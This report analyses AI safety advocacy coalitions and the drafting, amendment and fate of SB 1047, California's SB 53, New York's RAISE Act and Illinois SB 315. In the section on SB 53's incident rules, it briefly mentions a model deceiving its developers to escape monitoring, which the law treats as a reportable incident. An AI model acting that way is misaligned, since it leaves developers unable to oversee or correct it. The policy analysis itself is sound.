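Since most voters care more about other issues, advocates look for organized groups whose members already feel strongly about some part of AI. Encode lets the groups it recruits speak for themselves, so a parent whose child died can talk about chatbots and a Nashville singer can talk about voice cloning without endorsing a theory of superintelligence. The safety groups also need other people to speak for them on the right. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes a survey in which fewer than 2 percent of effective altruists and alignment researchers identified as conservative.

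Groups can oppose a policy together more easily than they can agree on a replacement. Revanur said this helped Encode and its allies unite people with very different goals against federal preemption of state AI laws. An Encode colleague runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies. After several joint campaigns, partners who dislike a line in a bill will usually call to ask about it before they object. Joint letters show legislators how wide the agreement is. In 2025, for instance, seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws shortly before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

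A coalition that wants to pass a law needs demands that all its members can accept. The September 2026 letter to the Senate described its demands as a minimum, which left each signatory free to ask for more. Two AI safety groups and an economic justice group, Economic Security California Action, sponsored California's SB 53. Labor, civil society groups and Anthropic supported it, according to the California State Assembly.

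A coalition's members may agree only on the policies that matter least for severe risks. A legislator who wants to satisfy voters worried about AI can pass a chatbot law and leave frontier models alone. When Qureshi raised this problem, Revanur replied that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will support. For example, she said, its general counsel checks how every child safety bill proposed by a partner would affect free speech.

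That practice can keep Encode from endorsing a bad bill, but it may not protect the focus on severe risks, since a child safety bill could pass the free speech check and still do nothing about them. Encode also cannot control which bills its partners fight hardest for.

### Allies on the right and left

The conservative case for AI safety combines child protection, religious belief, distrust of technology companies and states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a new Texas law protecting children, though she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly. The 17 governors who opposed the moratorium endorsed President Trump's goal of American AI dominance in the same letter.

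On the left, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in spring 2026. It would ban new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective," share its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. The bill appeals to people worried about extinction because fewer data centers would mean less computing power for training dangerous models. But it does not define "safe" or "effective," and Transformer noted that it had almost no chance of passing and no plan for an international treaty.

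Democrats and Republicans both want AI kept under human control and workers protected, and Labow reports similar levels of support in each party. The parties differ more on environmental harm and competition with other countries, which are central to the argument over data centers. A national ban on building data centers is also awkward for conservatives who joined the coalition to defend states' powers.

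Local opposition to data centers crosses party lines, but it stems mostly from concerns other than AI safety. Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of adults opposed having a data center in their community. When it offered opponents three possible reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. A developer that solved those problems could win over many opponents without making its AI any safer.

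Humans First tried to bring the left and the right into one organization. CAIS staff incorporated it in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a loan. The progressive organizer Alexander McCoy led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organize the rally before the January 6 Capitol riot, led its right wing. In April it became a purely conservative group, with plans for a separate one on the left. Kremer told Transformer (*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*) that formal ties between the two sides made it hard for either to keep its supporters' trust. Even after the split, some progressives who planned to attend a protest in New Jersey that summer wrote to the local organizer with concerns about Humans First's politics.

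### The dispute over a popular movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht gives the fullest criticism of these alliances in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that a popular movement needs simple, lasting demands, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. For example, a demand to pause AI at GPT-4's level of ability would by now be unworkable. The movement's supporters also could not see extinction risk falling, so they would tend to drift toward causes with more visible results, such as jobs or the environment. Leicht adds that if safety funders create the movement, opponents can dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured, and protesters' mistakes can damage the credibility of expert groups.

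McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organized groups that turn up will decide what the law contains. On this view, safety advocates who stay away to protect their message will have no influence. Sherman argued that people who first worry about their children or a nearby data center can come to care about extinction.

Events in 2026 gave some support to both positions. Leicht's warning about funding proved accurate when conservative critics used Humans First's links to CAIS against it. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile account, told conservatives that the people who had recruited them would control the resulting rules. But the protesters in New Jersey were local residents, and few of them knew much about Humans First beyond its name. There is less evidence that nearer concerns lead to concern about extinction. When Ocasio-Cortez announced the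 moratorium bill with Sanders, she used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs.

Leicht objects only to some coalitions. He recommends a range of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake in AI, and names Encode as a model. Encode's alliance of parents, performers and conservatives is close to that proposal, as long as each group keeps its own name and cause.

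## Writing and defending a state bill: California's SB 1047

SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill, combined most of what safety groups ask of developers: published safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection and liability. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### From introduction to the final votes

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, announced his plans in September 2023 with SB 294, which stated goals but contained no detailed rules. He introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, with three outside sponsors. The CAIS Action Fund paid for lobbyists, and its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, explained the bill's amendments to the public. Encode, then called Encode Justice, promoted the bill as a bipartisan measure. Economic Security California Action, through its director, Teri Olle, presented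 it as a way to hold "Big Tech accountable" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

The bill met little resistance at first, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener in August that she had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats website, 2024).

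In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter. Wiener's version had let developers exempt a model from most of the rules by certifying, before training it, that it would not have dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee agreed that the exemption was confusing, but it solved the problem by removing the exemption, so that every developer of a large enough model would have to assess the model's risks. It also made outside audits mandatory.

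The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on August 15 with many further amendments. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate, original passage | 32 | 1 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

Wiener's office announced slightly different totals. It reported an Assembly vote of 49 to 15, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9. Members can add or change votes after a roll call, which probably explains the difference. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly members in favor.

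Wiener had amended the bill to answer its critics, but the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine. The Assembly majority was six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), aimed to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale from an AI model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

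Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a "safety and security protocol," the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

The developer also had to be able to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

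Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to get an independent audit every year and publish a redacted report. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

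Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It also applied to warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to each person who used it.

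The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations, but only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

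The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It directed the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, although the plan depended on later funding.

### Which models it covered

The bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, at about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, would exceed the first threshold. If each rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take about 71 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $142 million, so the bill would cover the model, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be about $14 million. At $1.40, it would cost about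 $99 million, and the bill would not cover the model, regardless of how dangerous it was.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, would also have fallen outside the bill. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, misapplied one of the bill's computing thresholds in a letter to Wiener. The firm wrote that at least three models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But it was counting the computation used for the models' initial training, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning, or further training, of a model the bill already covered.

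A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the computing power cost more than $10 million. At the prices in the example, that many operations would cost about $42 million, so a startup could have spent $20 million on fine-tuning without taking on those duties. From 2027, the state could change the thresholds for operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

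The original developer was supposed to remain responsible for copies fine-tuned below the threshold, but the bill's final wording seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it included copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and left out cheaper ones. Even cheap fine-tuning can matter a great deal. The privacy committee cited OpenAI guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, compared with the 13 trillion tokens reportedly used to train GPT-4. The original developer would still have had to explain how its tests dealt with such changes.

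### The August amendments

Most of the August amendments followed requests from Anthropic. In a July 23 letter to the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all of the company's proposed changes. Its main objection was that the state could punish companies for failing to meet untested safety standards even if nobody was harmed. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

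The table draws on Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and on the letters from Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz.

| Amendment | Who had asked for it or objected to the old text | What the bill lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator, and give its main duties to an existing agency | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz objected to the division's discretion | A specialized office to review developers' filings and advise the attorney general |
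| Allow fines only for harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Fines for unsafe practices before they endanger anyone |
| Replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz called the old term vague | Probably some rigor |
| Remove the penalty of perjury for false statements | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | A personal deterrent for executives |
| Set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Anthropic; open-source developers wanted more protection | Duties for people who make a model dangerous cheaply |
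| Require a record of specific tests before release instead of before training | Anthropic | A list of planned tests before training starts |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Anthropic, startups and larger companies | Little related to safety |
| Let contractors use the developer's whistleblower channel | Anthropic, which wanted to remove contractors altogether | Separate channels at contractors |

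The new "reasonable care" standard is familiar from negligence law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concluded that the change probably meant less rigor in safety but more legal certainty. Ari Kagan, a startup founder who backed the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened it, but he still wanted it to pass.

Some critics on the other side exaggerated the losses. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* said that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe. The final text contains no such limit, and Anthropic complained that the attorney general could still go to court before any harm occurred. The bill did become weaker than Anthropic had proposed in its treatment of developers that published no safety plan. The company had wanted the state to act against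 them, but the final text imposed no fine unless harm or an imminent threat followed.

The amendments also strengthened parts of the bill. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just send them to the regulator. The state would write binding rules for auditors. The oversight board grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

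On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," but that it was not certain of this. It described the new version as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Wiener had not accepted Anthropic's requests to drop the checks on cloud customers, to allow 15 days for incident reports, or to narrow whistleblower protection as much as it wanted. The letter helped the sponsors, but Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

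### The case against the bill and the replies

Opponents' most technical objection was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce said that developers could not shut down copies they did not control. In early August, Andreessen Horowitz correctly said that the bill still seemed to require developers to do so for covered models. The final version limited the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control.

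That fixed the shutdown problem, but developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent harm from modified copies. In a letter to the Assembly speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that this would push companies toward closed models, and that people in California could download open models released in other states. Calvin replied that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the person who caused the harm. This answers the charge of automatic liability but not the concern about incentives. A company can monitor users and withdraw access if it keeps its model closed, but not once it has published the weights.

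Investors objected mainly to the burden on startups. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that. It also said that training runs were using about four times more computing power each year, so the bill would soon cover many more companies. Supporters answered that the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to the money a company had raised. If computing became cheaper, the bill would stop covering models trained with 10²⁶ operations once that training cost less than $100 million. The investors' prediction would still come true if startups kept spending more on each model, but a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can probably afford a compliance team.

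Meta and Google said the state should regulate people who misuse AI rather than developers, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. Anthropic gave the best reply in its July letter, though it did not yet support the bill. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack. It is therefore reasonable to expect developers to look for catastrophic misuse and guard against it.

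Some supporters were less convincing when they played down the bill's effect on liability. Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that developers were already liable under existing law. The firm replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. SB 1047 would have added to existing law by voiding contract terms that shifted or waived liability for violations. The investors exaggerated the bill's criminal liability. They warned that founders could be prosecuted for leaving out an unlikely risk, although they conceded that perjury requires a willful falsehood. The August amendments removed the perjury provision.

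OpenAI argued that AI safety needed federal rules. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, calling for a "clear federal framework" to keep the United States ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He told CalMatters that he would probably not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, but that Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s except the TikTok ban. Andreessen Horowitz went further, arguing that the bill would violate the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce more than it benefited California, a question no court decided because the bill was vetoed.

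Several senior California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Eight of them, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on August 15 that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful," according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

Lofgren and Eshoo's stronger argument was that tests and standards for AI safety were too undeveloped to support a law this restrictive. Supporters could answer that the bill let companies design their own tests and asked only for reasonable care. But that flexibility makes it hard for a developer to know in advance which tests a court will consider reasonable. Anthropic accepted that the science was undeveloped and that flexible rules left developers uncertain, but concluded that the amended bill was still probably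 worth passing.

Academics were on both sides. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill. Ng preferred narrower laws on problems such as deepfake pornography. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported it, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Some critics questioned the sponsors' motives, noting that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, held a stake in an AI safety company.

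Supporters had also recruited people from outside AI research. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, although he owned an AI company that it might have covered. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in its favor, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement of support.

### The veto message compared with the bill

Newsom's (2024) objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* were to the bill's method. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI risks to national security.

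He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The criticism is fair, because the state could lower the threshold for computing operations, but only new legislation could lower the $100 million cost minimum. Apart from the whistleblower provisions, almost nothing in the bill would have applied to a cheap model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

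Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a company used its AI in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. That is true, but it matters less for the harms the bill addressed. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous even if nobody uses it in a hospital or a bank. The setting matters much more for harms such as discrimination in lending, which SB 1047 did not try to prevent.

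His claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system is misleading. A developer would have had to test the whole model, even if most people used it to write emails. But the tests concerned only critical harms, and the bill set no standards for the emails.

Finally, Newsom said that regulation must keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence about where it is heading. The bill required the state to update its thresholds every year in light of technical developments and scientific literature, and to keep its guidance consistent with that of the federal AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom praised. He did not mention the update process, though he could reasonably have doubted that it would be fast enough, since the first update was not due until January 2027.

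Wiener said that Governor Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. These criticisms can be consistent if Newsom wanted rules based on how people use AI rather than on model size. But such rules might have covered many more companies, including the startups that the bill's opponents said they wanted to protect.

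### Why Newsom vetoed it

The simplest explanation is that Newsom meant what he wrote. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills on specific risks in the previous 30 days, and on the day of the veto he announced that experts including Li would help the state develop "workable guardrails." However, a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. He was therefore willing to regulate models by size at least sometimes, and he may have objected more to SB 1047's audits and liability than his message suggests.

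Another possible explanation for the veto is pressure from industry. OpenAI, Meta, Google, leading investors and business groups had opposed the bill, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) presents the veto in the context of their opposition. Newsom's message began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This shows that he was thinking about the industry's importance to the state, but he could have done so without being lobbied.

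Opposition from other Democrats may have made it easier for Newsom to veto the bill. He did not accept their argument that California should leave the subject to Congress, but his complaint that the bill lacked an empirical basis closely resembles one that Lofgren and Eshoo had made six weeks earlier. Many other critics had said something similar, so he may not have taken it from Lofgren and Eshoo.

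Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had underrated the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process." The order of events supports this. The perjury clause, the pricing rules and the Frontier Model Division stayed in the bill until August, so opponents had months to campaign against provisions that Wiener eventually removed. By the time he did, eight members of Congress had written to the governor and OpenAI was about to declare its opposition. Earlier concessions might have prevented some of this, although OpenAI's demand for federal rules would have applied to almost any state bill.

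The most likely account combines these explanations. Newsom wanted some kind of AI safety law but would not sign one that the state's most valuable industry and senior Democrats opposed, especially when he had doubts about its design. Polls showing majority support did not outweigh that opposition.

The legislature did not override the veto by the November 30 deadline. In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors said supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and expected work on new standards to begin the following year.

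## Revising the bill after a veto: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

Less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models. The laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. They leave out SB 1047's fines based on the cost of training and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

### The expert working group

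In September 2024 Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state on AI rules. Li had opposed SB 1047, but the experts who reviewed the group's draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill.

The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify," in which companies publish information about their safety practices and outsiders can check it. It also called for protecting whistleblowers and independent testers, and for a system for reporting harmful incidents.

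Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The group counted simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that had already happened. By that standard, a state can act before a catastrophe. The group also favored policies that produce new evidence, which helps answer the objection that AI safety tests were too undeveloped to put into law. A state can require a company to publish its test results without deciding which tests are best.

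### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May. In July he amended it to include the working group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund.

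SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports, whistleblower protection and the plan for CalCompute. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the checks on cloud customers and the state oversight board. It also kept the audit requirement until September 2025, when Wiener removed it along with several other provisions.

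The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists late changes to the bill that it says were meant to address opponents' concerns. The changes removed the audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue above which the main duties apply to a developer from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors are no longer protected as whistleblowers, so an outside tester who reports a danger is not covered.

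The amendments also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The theft of a model's weights now counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a frontier model and no one was killed or injured, that clause would not require the developer to tell the state. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

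SB 53 also added a requirement that developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and that large developers include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The committee considered reporting on internal use important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release.

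For the model in the earlier example, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of about $14 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish a framework or breaking its own, even if nobody is hurt, but the maximum is $1 million however serious the harm.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and was the only frontier developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. It praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without a law, companies could cut back their safety programs to compete. Trade associations led the opposition. The Chamber of Progress objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), but the final bill did not include one.

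The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and objected to the revenue test because, they argued, a small company can build a dangerous model. The working group had made the same point, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The criticism is reasonable, but dropping the test would have put heavier duties on startups, and the Chamber had attacked SB 1047 in its 2024 poll for threatening small startups with fines.

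The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate accepted the amended version 29 to 8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry. Like SB 1047, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

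After technology companies lobbied against the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers pass agreed amendments (Davis Polk). The amendments replaced the act's main text with one based largely on California's SB 53. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

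The rewrite of New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced the $100 million training-cost test with California's revenue test for the main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York's final text has no whistleblower protections.

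It is less clear whether Hochul also removed an audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed one, but that it was dropped in negotiations under heavy industry influence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual independent audit among the act's duties. But IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the original act required annual safety reviews, which need not involve an outsider. Legislators may therefore have dropped the audit requirement before they passed the bill.

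New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry it out, funded by large developers. These developers must file a statement identifying their owners and renew it every two years, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could demand more disclosure without new legislation.

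Revanur counted the law as a success for Encode, though she told Qureshi that the California and New York laws were "obviously first steps." New York's final act is somewhat stricter than California's law on reporting and oversight, but much weaker than the bill New York's legislature passed.

### How Illinois came to require audits

Illinois SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending. In May 2026 the state Senate replaced the entire text with an AI safety bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The Senate passed it 52 to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

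Encode campaigned for the bill, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported it, according to an NBC 5 Chicago report that Encode reposted. Much of the rest of the technology lobby fought it. The support of two leading developers probably helped the audit requirement survive, because trade associations could no longer claim to speak for the whole industry.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

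The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Because the law sets no minimum standard for the safety framework, a company could pass the audit by following a weak plan or fail it by not fully carrying out an ambitious one.

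The table compares the laws using the California statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois act. The information on Illinois penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
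|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish reports on new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Same, plus an annual ownership statement |
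| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |

Frontier developers with less revenue have to report incidents and publish a short description of each new model. In California and New York, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

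### Campaigns in Republican-led states

In early 2026 Encode and the Secure AI Project backed similar bills from Republican legislators in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. The fullest account comes from the Washington Examiner, which criticized the groups and emphasized their links to liberal donors.

In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January. On January 15, a Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have required companies that operate chatbots to publish safety plans and set up a formal system for reducing risks. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state, about as much as Encode reported for one quarter of federal lobbying in 2025.

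In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a bill days later. Encode also paid for a poll that found wide support for the bill, then cited the poll in mass text messages asking voters to contact their legislators. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which also relied on a poll they had commissioned.

The Examiner presented the timing as evidence that outside groups were driving the bills. The groups clearly coordinated, and the similar bills suggest the groups were circulating model legislation, text written for legislators in several states to adapt. But the timing does not show that the donation persuaded Fiefia, since groups often give to legislators who already agree with them. The Secure AI Project said much of the interest came from elected officials who approached it.

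None of the three campaigns seems to have produced a law like California's in the 2026 sessions. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier law. The Trump administration had tried to stop state AI regulation in all three Republican-led states, which gave legislators there a reason for caution that Illinois Democrats did not have.

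### Whether each law makes the next easier

Encode says that SB 1047's failure made SB 53 possible, and that each new law makes the next one easier to pass. The first claim is partly right, because Newsom set up the working group after vetoing SB 1047, and Wiener used its report to revise the bill. Anthropic also said that its support for SB 53 reflected lessons from the earlier bill.

The California Senate passed both bills by similar margins, with final votes of 30 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on the much milder SB 53. The governor changed position, though he might have signed a transparency bill in 2024 if the legislature had sent him one. SB 1047's failure helped the later campaign, but its supporters would have gained more if it had become law, because California would have had mandatory audits in 2026, two years before Illinois.

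The later laws better support the second claim. Illinois used the California and New York template, including New York's 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and added audits. The Illinois law will also let developers comply with federal rules instead, but only if those rules require equivalent audits, which makes it harder for a weak federal standard to replace the state's.

A precedent can also weaken the next law, as New York shows. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 cannot explain that vote, but it gave Hochul a milder text that she could substitute for New York's. The Illinois audits restored a requirement that advocates had lost in California, where SB 1047 had included it. The California working group had noted in June 2025 that both New York and Illinois were considering bills with annual audits.

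Other changes may have helped the Illinois bill as much as the earlier laws did. By 2026 the public was more worried about AI, and large developers wanted states to adopt similar rules. The precedent also seems to have helped less in Republican-led states, where opponents could portray the bills as a left-wing project.

### The objection that companies already did this

Critics can quote the laws' supporters to argue that these rules change little. The Secure AI Project told California legislators that SB 53's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. SB 53 says that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough.

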